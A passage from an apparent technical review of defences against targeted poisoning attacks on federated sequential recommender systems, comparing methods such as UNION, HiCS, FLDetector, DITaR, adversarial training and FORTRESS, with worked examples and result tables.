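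3. It identifies an honest cluster with the help of the known clients, and provisionally keeps isolated uploads too.
4. A small generator network creates artificial points along the edge of the honest cluster.
5. The server clusters everything again. The artificial points can act as bridges between the honest cluster and real uploads that lay just outside it.
6. It averages only the real uploads in the final honest cluster.

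EnCAgg does not force the uploads into two groups, so it need not flag any clients in a round without attackers. Its tests use two image datasets and MIND, a news-recommendation dataset that *UA-FedRec* (2022) also uses in attacks on federated news recommenders. However, its threat model covers attackers who want to degrade the model and does not mention promoting an article. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that EnCAgg consistently outperforms the defences they compared it with, at both low and high shares of malicious clients.

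The PCA step could miss very small targeted attacks. Suppose honest uploads have a standard deviation of 1 along each of the two directions in which tastes differ most, and barely vary in a third. If six malicious clients among 6,040 all push a distance L in that third direction, they add a variance of only about L²/1,000. PCA would select that direction only if L were greater than about 32. If L were smaller, the server would discard most of the evidence before clustering.

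Detection is also sensitive to the choice of known honest clients. A company could use its employees' devices, but two employees with similar tastes would produce a small radius and leave more honest users outside the cluster. The artificial bridges might add some of these users back, but they might also add a malicious client that had stayed close to the edge.

### Measuring what an upload does to the model

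UNION, the defence that Yu and colleagues published with ClusterAttack, checks how evenly the item embeddings are spread after a client's upload. ClusterAttack pulls the embeddings into dense clusters, so an uneven spread is a warning sign.

Honest clients first make the signal clearer by adding a contrastive task to their training. It pulls together the embeddings of items from the same history and pushes them away from 15 items that the user has not chosen, which tends to spread the whole table evenly. For each client, the server then applies that client's gradient alone to a copy of the table, draws 500 items at random and computes

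$$d_i = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j<k}\lVert v_j - v_k\rVert^2$$

Here T is 500, v_j and v_k are the embeddings of two drawn items, and d_i is the average squared distance between pairs after the update from client *i*. A statistical test estimates whether the clients' d_i values form more than one group. If they do, the server splits the clients into two clusters and discards the smaller one. Otherwise it keeps all clients.

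The test for a single group is important because most rounds may contain no attacker. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 1% of all clients are malicious, about 60% of rounds would have no attacker. At 0.1%, about 95% would have none. Any client the server discarded in those rounds would be honest.

UNION worked well against ClusterAttack, the attack it was designed to counter. With 5% malicious clients, ClusterAttack reduced the HR@5 of a federated matrix factorisation model on MovieLens-1M from 0.0355 to 0.0195. UNION combined with a limit on upload length restored it to 0.0335. Attackers who added the contrastive task to their own loss to avoid detection did even less damage, because that task conflicts with the goal of the attack. Yu and colleagues report similar trends for SASRec but don't give the figures, and they report accuracy instead of detection and false-alarm rates.

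Promoting one item is much harder to detect. On MovieLens-1M, a random draw of 500 films includes the target only about one time in seven. Even then, the target belongs to 499 of the 124,750 pairs, or 0.4%, so an attack that mainly moves the target's row would hardly change d_i. The contrastive task may also help the attacker, since *Robust federated contrastive recommender system against targeted model poisoning attack* found that more evenly spread embeddings made such attacks easier.

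Other defences measure whether an upload helps or harms the recommender. Hao, Chen and colleagues published one such defence, GuardCQ, in 2024 with an untargeted attack. According to the survey by Mi and colleagues, it looks for malicious interactions by quantifying contributions. *Defending federated recommender systems against untargeted attacks* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related scheme, ConDA, which estimates each client's Shapley value. This is the average change in performance when that client joins each possible group of other clients.

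Suppose a model trained by either Anna or Ben alone has a hit ratio of 0.20, and one trained by both has 0.30. Anna adds 0.20 if she joins first and 0.10 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.15. A client that makes most groups worse has a negative value. Calculating exact Shapley values for thousands of clients is impractical, so ConDA approximates them. The server has no validation data, so the clients make the estimates and a majority vote combines them. The server then gives harmful clients less influence when it builds the new model.

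Liang and colleagues found that ConDA outperformed robust aggregation rules on film and music data, but this was again under untargeted attacks. Under a targeted attack, there is little for such a score to measure. For SASRec on Steam, the accuracy lost to all four malicious clients combined was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and each client's share was smaller still. Much of the loss probably also appears only after the target item has entered users' recommendation lists, so the warning would come late.

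An honest person whose tastes few others share can also look harmful by this measure, because they may improve recommendations for a small group and slightly worsen them for everyone else. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that the scores themselves are susceptible to significant distortion.

CrossEU is closer to the problem of targeted promotion. According to Mi and colleagues, it identifies malicious gradients by analysing how honest users' updates behave. The paper that introduced CrossEU also presents a targeted attack, StairClimbing, but it concerns collaborative filtering, not sequential models.

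### Following a client from round to round

FLDetector, a 2022 method for federated learning in general, checks whether a client's uploads are consistent over time. If a client always trains on the same data, its gradient should change mainly because the shared model has changed. The server can therefore predict the next gradient from the previous one:

$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

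Here g_i^{t−1} is the previous gradient from client *i*, w_t − w_{t−1} is the change in the model, and H^t is an estimate of how gradients respond to such changes. The server averages each client's prediction errors over recent rounds. If the averages seem to form more than one group, the server splits the clients into two groups and removes the one with the larger errors. FLDetector's original tests used image classifiers.

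Honest recommender clients are less predictable. If a client samples a new unchosen film each round for every film in its history, about half the rows it updates are new each time. A client that uses Explicit Boosting on one fixed history has a steadier objective, so its uploads could be more consistent than an honest client's. In the two-part attack, a client searches for a new replacement and draws 100 new random films each round, so its uploads may vary about as much as an honest client's.

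Real changes in taste would add to the prediction errors. A benign user who has a child and starts watching cartoons would suddenly send different gradients. Partial participation also makes prediction harder. If the server draws 60 of 6,040 clients per round, it receives a gradient from each client about once every hundred rounds, so the client's previous gradient was computed on a much older version of the model.

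An attacker can also manipulate a reputation built up over time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues consider malicious clients that decide independently in each round whether to poison, and send honest gradients in the other rounds to gain trust. EnCAgg therefore clusters the uploads anew each round. Skipping rounds reduces an attacker's influence, but when more clients were malicious, exposure under the two-part attack declined little after its peak, so an attacker with enough clients might be able to skip some rounds without losing much exposure.

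### Watching for items that rise too fast

Every malicious client in a targeted attack has to promote the same item, so the combined change in that item's row may be conspicuous even when each client's upload is not. HiCS, the defence that Yuan and colleagues published alongside PSMU in 2023, works partly at the item level, by restricting items whose gradients are unusually large. It never labels a client as malicious, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate.

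The server shortens any client's item gradients that exceed a fixed length of 1, adds all the gradients together, and stores the sums in a memory bank with one row per item. In each round it releases only the 10% of rows with the largest accumulated gradients, and clears them from the bank. The others wait, which gives honest clients time to send opposing gradients. Finally, the server shortens any released row g_j that is longer than the average:

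$$g_j \leftarrow g_j\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{average length of released rows}}{\lVert g_j\rVert}\right)$$

On MovieLens-1M, the server releases about 370 rows at a time. If the target's row has a length of 50 and every other row has a length of 1, the average length is 1.13, and the target's gradient shrinks from 50 to 1.13.

The table shows the highest ER@5 that PSMU reached during training. The results were the same for MovieLens-1M and Amazon music except where stated.

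| Defence | NCF, 0.1% malicious | LightGCN, 0.1% malicious | Both models, 1% and 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Limit on each client only | 0.1 (MovieLens-1M), 0.0 (music) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Client limit and memory bank | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Full HiCS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The memory bank was enough against a very small attack, but only the limit on each item's total stopped larger ones. An attacker can get around a limit on individual clients by adding more malicious clients, but this doesn't get around a limit on the item. HiCS did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and it increased accuracy on the sparse music data, apparently by preventing overfitting.

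A later attack did much better against HiCS. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* reports that it remained strongly effective, also on non-sequential recommenders. One possible reason is that it ran for longer, since HiCS limits how far the target moves in each round but does not reverse the movement. Yuan and colleagues' plots cover roughly 20 global epochs, with the attack starting at the eighth, while the later attack started at round 50 of 300. The attacks also differ, so only a longer test of PSMU under HiCS would show whether duration explains the result.

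HiCS filters only item gradients because Yuan and colleagues expect honest clients to outweigh malicious ones on shared parameters. On a sequential model, it would therefore leave the encoder unprotected, which the two-part attack also changes.

HiCS would also slow the model's response to a genuine surge in an item's popularity, the equivalent of a false alarm. For example, a film that wins an award may attract many new viewers in a week. Mi and colleagues point out that item popularity and user interests change constantly, while most research on federated recommenders assumes fixed users and items. On fixed datasets, HiCS rarely has to distinguish a genuine surge from an attack.

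### What raw histories would add

A centralised service can inspect interactions directly. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of both centralised and federated systems, divides defences into two main types, filtering out poisoned data and robust training. Such a filter can use detailed information. For example, DITaR, from *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), looks for fake orders inside the histories of real customers.

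DITaR builds two representations of each interaction. The collaborative one mainly reflects which items people choose together, and the semantic one comes from a language model's encoding of the items' descriptions. A genuine purchase should be plausible under both. DITaR scores each interaction on how much the two representations differ, how much their predictions differ, unusual popularity, and breaks in the local pattern of the history. It then flags interactions whose combined score exceeds a threshold.

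An exploratory purchase can also look odd. DITaR deliberately uses a lenient threshold, so it flags more interactions than there are fake ones. It then uses an influence function to estimate whether removing each flagged interaction would improve predictions on clean validation data. It reverses the training effect of only those that seem harmful, and takes small corrective steps on clean data to protect ordinary recommendations.

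Qin, Li and colleagues tested DITaR on centralised SASRec, GRU4Rec and BERT4Rec. They altered the histories of 30% of users in three ways: repeating an item, replacing items with unrelated ones, and swapping the order of two items. The table gives SASRec's NDCG@10.

| Training or repair | MovieLens-1M | Amazon Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.2449 | 0.2036 |
| Retraining without the fake orders | 0.2406 | 0.1971 |
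| DITaR | 0.2470 | 0.2032 |

DITaR needed 5 epochs, compared with 140 and 175 for retraining. Without the influence check, its result on Beauty fell to 0.1941, which shows that acting on every alarm hurts accuracy. Swapping items improved the recommender, perhaps because it discouraged overfitting. The paper says DITaR's detection has high precision and strong recall, but gives no figures for either. Its tests also measure accuracy, so they do not show whether DITaR would lower a promoted item's ranking again.

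A federated server would have the item descriptions and the current model, but not the individual interactions or their gradients. It would also need clean validation histories, perhaps from volunteers. Asking clients to run the detector would not help, because malicious clients could skip it.

Even a server with access to clients' histories might not detect the two-part attack. The altered history contains only one substitute, which resembles the original item, and the client could show the server its real history and still upload a poisoned gradient. DITaR's method depends on the model having learned from the data that the server inspects, but under model poisoning the uploaded gradient need not come from that data.

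### When the server cannot see individual uploads

Most of these detectors need access to what each client sends, which conflicts with privacy because the rows a client updates can reveal which items its user has chosen. Mi and colleagues describe systems in which honest clients hide these choices by adding randomly chosen items to their uploads. This makes honest uploads noisier and malicious clients harder to detect.

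Secure aggregation protects users more thoroughly by hiding everything except the sum. Suppose an honest client wants to send 1 and a malicious client wants to send 50. They agree on a random number, such as 730, which the honest client adds and the malicious client subtracts. The server receives 731 and −680. It can't recover either client's value from these, but their sum is still 51. Real systems do this with many clients and long lists of numbers.

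*SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a secure protocol for recommenders with large embedding tables. It reveals only the aggregated model to the server, hiding individual updates and which items each user has rated. Compared with other secure protocols, it reduces communication by up to 90 times and computation on users' devices by up to 70 times, which makes it more practical on phones.

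Under such a protocol, the server cannot calculate the overlaps in FLARE, the similarity scores in GShield, the clusters in EnCAgg, the spread after each upload in UNION or the prediction errors in FLDetector. It also cannot enforce the first limit in HiCS, because that limit applies to individual clients. Some researchers are trying to reconcile the two aims. For example, *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell Amat and Pejó, 2025) is about privacy-preserving detection of misbehaviour in federated learning.

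Item-level signals remain available because the server still receives the total change to every row. The server could keep the memory bank and the second limit in HiCS, although Yuan and colleagues did not test them without the first limit. A single malicious client could then send an enormous gradient, but the limit on the item's total would still restrict its effect on the target.

The server could also monitor item exposure directly, because it has the complete sequential model. After each round, it can run the encoder on synthetic histories and count how often each item enters the top ten. Yuan and colleagues found that the items recommended most often to random synthetic users were nearly the same as those recommended most often to real users, which suggests that synthetic histories could work as probes on sequential models too. An obscure film that suddenly appeared in most of the lists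 would be easy to spot, but a person would still have to decide whether it was a real hit. An attack aimed at a small group, like the one by Yan and colleagues, could also go unnoticed if few of the synthetic histories resembled that group's.

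## Defences built into training and into what clients send

Some defences change how clients or the server train the model so that poisoned updates have less effect. Others replace model updates with something that gives an attacker less control. Neither kind limits or inspects uploads. Of these defences, only adversarial training and FORTRESS relate directly to targeted attacks on federated sequential recommenders. Qin et al. tested adversarial training against the two-part attack, and Nguyen et al. designed FORTRESS for this setting.

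### Training on altered histories

In adversarial training, a model practises on harmful inputs so that it learns to predict correctly despite them. Yue and colleagues developed a version for centralised sequential recommenders to counter their own substitution attack. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'}\ L\bigl(f_\theta(x'),\,y\bigr)\right]$$

where x′ is an altered history, y is the true next item and f_θ is the model with parameters θ. The inner step searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer step trains the model to predict y anyway.

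Because items can't change gradually, the method treats each item as a mixture of all the items in the catalogue. Suppose the catalogue has three films and the history contains the first, so the mixture starts at (1, 0, 0). If the loss rises fastest in the direction (−0.48, 0.64, −0.60), a step of size 1 gives (0.52, 0.64, −0.60). The method sets negative shares to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, which gives (0.45, 0.55, 0). The model then trains on a blend of the first two films' embeddings. Yue and colleagues did this for half of the items in each history, with three steps per item, and trained on the clean histories as well.

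They also tried Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling, which takes less computation because it replaces items with random blends of similar items instead of searching for the worst blend. The table shows how many percentage points the substitution attack added to the share of users with the target in their top ten.

| Centralised model and dataset | Ordinary training | Random blends | Adversarial training |
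|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 19.5 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| SASRec, Steam | 14.8 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens-1M | 26.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | 10.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

Adversarial training removed between a third and just under half of the attack's effect in these cases. It beat random blends in 30 of the paper's 40 comparisons, but random blends did slightly better in three of the four above. Adversarial training removed a larger share of the attack's effect when the target item was unpopular. On MovieLens-1M, averaged over four models, it reduced the attack's gain from 11.9 to 5.1 points for the least popular third of items, and from 47.8 to 36.8 for the most popular third. Accuracy on clean histories hardly changed for SASRec and BERT4Rec. The Steam dataset used here has 334,289 users, far more than the one in the federated tests.

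Adversarial training did almost nothing against the two-part attack. Qin and colleagues report that, with six malicious clients on MovieLens-1M, the federated SASRec had an ER@10 of 0.9950 with adversarial training and 0.9981 without it, a difference of about 19 users.

Adversarial training makes a user's summary less sensitive to changes in the history, but the two-part attack moves the target's row and leaves honest users' histories unchanged. Suppose a user's summary is (0.6, 0.8) and training has made it completely immune to substitutions. If malicious clients move the target's row from (0.1, 0) to (0.7, 0.8), the user's score for the target still rises from 0.06 to 1.06.

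Adversarial training might weaken the attack slightly, because replacing one item in a malicious client's history then changes that client's summary less. This could be why it helped on Steam when only two clients attacked. The target was just outside the top 20 for many users there, so a slightly weaker attack could make a visible difference. Adversarial training could also strengthen the attack, because if it makes the summaries of different histories more alike, a gradient computed on one client's history will promote the target to more of the other users.

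### How contrastive training can help an attacker

Contrastive training is a common way to improve recommenders when each user has little data, and the two-part attack uses it to move its target. In *Robust Federated Contrastive Recommender System against Model Poisoning Attack*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) adapted it to federated recommenders and found that it made targeted attacks easier. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Robust federated contrastive recommender system against targeted model poisoning attack*. All of its results come from NCF, a non-sequential model.

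A contrastive loss over users pushes each user's vector away from those of other users, but a client has only one user. The server therefore creates synthetic users (60 for MovieLens-1M) by drawing 30 items for each according to popularity and training a vector on them. Each client makes two noisy copies of its own user vector, and the loss pulls the copies together and pushes them away from the synthetic users. The client then uses each copy to compute a slightly different version of the item embeddings. A second loss pulls the two versions of each item together and pushes different items apart.

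When Yuan and colleagues ran A-hum with 0.1% malicious clients, the target item's exposure rose faster and further under contrastive training than under ordinary training on all four of their datasets. They attribute this to how the item embeddings are spread out. Under ordinary training, most popular items sit in a dense cluster, and an attacker has to move the target precisely into that cluster. Contrastive training scatters popular items among the rest, so the target has a better chance of ending up near a popular one.

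To test this explanation, they left out the contrastive losses and added a penalty on correlation between the dimensions of the item embeddings:

$$L_{uni} = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert C\rVert_F$$

Here C is the correlation matrix of the d dimensions, and ‖C‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With 32 dimensions, the penalty is 1 if all the dimensions rise and fall together and about 0.18 if they are uncorrelated. As Yuan and colleagues gave the penalty more weight, the embeddings spread more evenly and A-hum achieved more exposure. This is better evidence than the comparison of training methods alone, because contrastive training changes much besides the spread.

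The explanation may not fully apply to SASRec. In a dot-product model, popular items whose embeddings point in different directions appeal to different users, so a target that resembles one of them might reach only that item's audience. A dense cluster of popular items would be harder to enter, but a target inside it could reach nearly everyone. The effect does extend beyond NCF, though. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) reports that contrastive training also disperses item embeddings and raises the target's exposure in graph recommenders, which learn from the links between users and items.

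### Keeping ordinary items away from popular ones

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is a regulariser, an extra loss that the server applies to the item embeddings at the end of each pass through the clients. The server divides the catalogue into popular and normal items, draws a sample S of the normal ones, and minimises

$$L_{reg} = \sum_{i \in H} -\log\frac{e^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{\cos(v_i,v_j)/\tau}}$$

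where H is the set of popular items, v_i and v_j are item embeddings, and τ is the temperature. The numerator is constant, so the loss can fall only if the sampled items become less similar to the popular ones. With a temperature of 0.1, an item whose similarity to a hit film is 0.9 counts about 3,000 times as much as one whose similarity is 0.1. The push therefore falls mostly on items that have come unusually close to a popular item, as a promoted target would.

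The server needs only the combined embedding table and a measure of popularity, such as public view counts. The regulariser should therefore work with secure aggregation, which rules out most methods of detecting malicious clients.

The regulariser kept ER@5 at zero in most cases against both A-hum and PSMU. Only HiCS, which limits and delays changes to each item's embedding, performed as well. The median, the trimmed mean (which discards extreme values before averaging) and Krum (which selects a single client's gradient for each item) failed on some datasets. The table shows how several of these defences affected Recall@20, the average share of a user's held-back items that appear in the top 20 of the full catalogue.

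| Federated NCF | MovieLens-1M | Amazon Phone | Amazon Video | QB-Article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.44% | 5.91% | 4.63% | 6.24% |
| Contrastive training | 4.66% | 5.97% | 5.35% | 7.41% |
| With median | 2.77% | 3.71% | 3.10% | 4.76% |
| With HiCS | 4.44% | 5.91% | 5.32% | 6.83% |
| With regulariser | 4.84% | 5.93% | 5.67% | 6.96% |

The median reduced recall by between 36% and 42%, far more than in the matrix factorisation tests on MovieLens-1M, where the loss was almost zero. Yuan and colleagues' regulariser raised NDCG@20 on all four datasets, but recall fell slightly on Amazon Phone and by 6% on QB-Article, a dataset of article reading. These results only partly support their description of it as the only defence that improves the recommender.

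Neither attack was adapted to the regulariser, and training lasted only about 20 passes through the clients. A longer attack later got past HiCS, so zero exposure after a short run is not conclusive. An attacker might also inflate the target's view count until the server classifies it as popular, and the regulariser would then stop pushing it away. The regulariser would also push away a new film that is legitimately becoming a hit, until the server updates its list of popular items.

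Zhang and colleagues put their defence against PIECK on the clients instead. Honest clients add two terms to their training loss, meant to disable the two versions of the attack. The first version aligns the target item with popular items, and the second uses popular items in place of users. Malicious clients can leave the terms out, so the defence depends on how far honest training changes the shared embeddings. They designed the defence for non-sequential recommenders. PIECK's second version relies on training to bring user vectors close to the embeddings of the items those users chose. SASRec's training has much the same effect on its summaries of users' histories, because the model scores an item by the dot product of the summary and the item's embedding. Weakening that resemblance in a sequential model might therefore make its recommendations worse.

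### FORTRESS on the client

Nguyen et al. combine several of these ideas in FORTRESS. The encoder can be SASRec or GRU4Rec, an older recurrent model. Each honest client minimises

$$L_u = L_{rec} + \lambda_{CL}L_{CL} + \lambda_{TCR}L_{TCR}$$

where L_rec is the ordinary loss for predicting the next item, L_CL is the sum of three contrastive losses, and L_TCR discourages sudden changes in a user's representation. The two λ values set the weights.

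The first contrastive loss applies to whole histories. The client makes two randomly altered copies of its user's history and trains the encoder to give them similar summaries. A missing click or a swapped pair of items should then have little effect on the summary. This resembles adversarial training, except that the alterations are random. It has the same limitation, because the two-part attack does not alter honest users' histories.

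The second concerns the user. The client encodes the full history, adds random noise to the summary twice and minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u',u'')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u',u_j)/\tau}}$$

where u′ and u″ are the noisy copies and the u_j are the summaries to compare them with. The technical report does not explain where a client gets other users' summaries. It stresses that all contrastive learning happens on the device and that clients share no representations. If the denominator contained only the client's own noisy copy u″, it would equal the numerator, and the loss would always be zero. The server's invented users solve this problem in the work of Yuan and colleagues, but FORTRESS has no equivalent.

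For the third loss, the client shifts the embedding of each item in the history by the gradient of the recommendation loss, which makes the prediction slightly worse. It then pulls two shifted copies of the same item together and pushes copies of different items apart. Nguyen et al. expect this to stop poisoned gradients from moving the embeddings of rarely chosen items. As written, however, the same formula produces both copies, so they are identical and pulling them together has no effect. The loss therefore only pushes different items in the same history apart, which spreads the embeddings. Yuan and colleagues found that such spreading makes attacks easier.

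The smoothing term compares two neighbouring stretches of one user's history:

$$L_{TCR} = \bigl\lVert F(S_t) - F(S_{t+1})\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here S_t is the earlier stretch, S_{t+1} is the later one, and F is the encoder's summary. If a user's summary moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the penalty is 0.08. If it moves to (0.8, −0.6), the penalty is 2. The penalty therefore trains the encoder to change a user's summary gradually, which should help when each device holds only a short, noisy history.

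Smoothing is less clearly helpful against poisoning. It makes summaries vary less with recent choices, and that variation may be partly what weakens Explicit Boosting on sequential models. Malicious clients can also ignore every term in the client loss and upload anything.

### FORTRESS on the server

Nguyen et al. accept that contrastive training disperses popular items and makes it easier for a poisoned item to appear near one. After averaging the clients' models, the server is supposed to correct this by adjusting the item embeddings to reduce two further losses.

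The separation loss has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' regulariser, but pushes popular items away from "suspicious or low-visibility" items instead of a sample of normal ones. The technical report does not specify how the server identifies these items. It mentions monitoring shifts in popularity and penalising sudden surges, but its formulas and algorithm include neither step. If the server used every item with few interactions, the separation loss would be nearly the same as the earlier regulariser. If it used a detector, the defence would depend on how often the detector raised false alarms or missed targets, and the report would need to describe the detector.

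On a sequential model, the separation loss also has a gap that did not matter in the same way for NCF. The loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, but SASRec's scores depend on that length. Suppose a user's summary is (1, 0) and a popular film has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), which gives it a score of 0.8. A target at (0.9, −2.86) scores 0.9 and overtakes the film, but the separation loss would not penalise it because the cosine similarity between the two items' embeddings is about −0.33. Limiting the length of each item's embedding would close this gap, but FORTRESS does not do so.

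The server's second loss keeps the area around each popular item compact:

$$L_{var} = \sum_{i\in H}\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\{f(v_j) : j\in N(i)\}\bigr)$$

where N(i) is the set of items near popular item *i* in the embedding space and f(v_j) is the model's representation of item *j*. Nguyen et al. intend this to keep bad items from blending into popular clusters. But N(i) contains whatever is nearby, including a target that has already got in. Suppose two popular films lie at 0 and 0.2 on a line and the target lies at 1.0, close enough to count as a neighbour. Their average is 0.4, and a training step of size 0.5 on the variance moves the target from 1.0 to 0.8, towards the films it is imitating. If the server has marked the target as suspicious, the separation loss pushes the other way, and the result depends on the weights. If it has not, the variance loss helps the attacker.

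The server terms also cover only part of the threat that Nguyen et al. describe, which includes attacks where a short trigger sequence in a user's history makes the model predict the target item. Malicious clients could teach the encoder to respond to such a sequence, but the server adjusts only the item embeddings. The two papers that Nguyen et al. cite for this danger introduced A-hum and PSMU, which attack models that ignore the order of items and so cannot respond to a trigger sequence.

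Nguyen et al. state that FORTRESS consistently outperformed the best existing methods in accuracy and robustness on two Amazon datasets (phones and baby products) and on the news dataset MIND. The technical report gives no figures and refers readers to an article in *Knowledge-Based Systems* for details. It therefore describes how FORTRESS is designed but doesn't establish how much protection it provides.

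Measuring exposure under A-hum and PSMU without the defence would help show whether older attacks in general are weaker on sequential models, or only Explicit Boosting and the modified A-ra.

*Empowering Contrastive Federated Sequential Recommendation with LLMs* presents LUMOS, a method in which a language model writes additional histories for contrastive training. Histories that agree with the user's real preferences serve as positive examples, and those that contradict them serve as negative examples. The abstract makes the broader claim that this improves robustness "under noisy and adversarial environments" without any special protection on the server, but it does not mention malicious clients or poisoned updates. Resistance to noisy histories would be useful, but adversarial training on SASRec shows that it can do little against an attacker who alters the model's parameters. Because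 LUMOS is contrastive, its effect on the spread of item embeddings would also need checking before anyone relied on it for security.

### Sending predictions instead of parameters

All of these defences still let a malicious client write to the shared model. *PTF-FSR* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes that possibility with a federated sequential recommender in which clients and the server exchange predictions about items instead of model parameters. The main motives are to let a company keep its model secret and to prevent traffic from growing with the model's size.

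The two-part attack in its present form could not run on such a system. A malicious client would have no shared embedding table to search for a replacement item, and could not upload a gradient for the target's row or the encoder. PIECK would lose the successive copies of the table that reveal which items are popular. The regulariser and the server terms in FORTRESS would still be possible, because the server has its own item embeddings.

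A malicious client can still send false predictions, such as that its user would almost certainly choose the target item, and the server will learn from them. This is closer to data poisoning than to model poisoning, but it gives the attacker more freedom than a fake history does, because the client can give any item a high score without inventing choices that lead up to it.

Scores give the defender an advantage because they have a natural limit, while gradients have no obvious one. Suppose, for simplicity, that the server averages the scores for one film from 6,040 clients. If the 6,034 honest clients send 0.01 and the six malicious ones send 1, the average rises only from 0.010 to 0.011. The attacker cannot increase its influence by sending 1,000, since the server can reject any score above 1.

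This protection weakens if clients send scores for only some items, which would bring back the problem of sparse updates. If only 23 honest clients and four malicious ones report on an obscure game, the same scores average 0.16. The server could choose a random set of items for every client to score. That would dilute the malicious reports but increase traffic.

Keeping the model secret also gives it only limited protection. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* showed that an attacker can build a useful copy of a centralised recommender from its output alone, and clients in PTF-FSR receive predictions as a normal part of training. An attacker could use the copy to plan fake histories or choose which false scores to send. The copy would be less exact than the model every client receives in ordinary federated learning, and the attacker would have to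 keep updating it as training continued.
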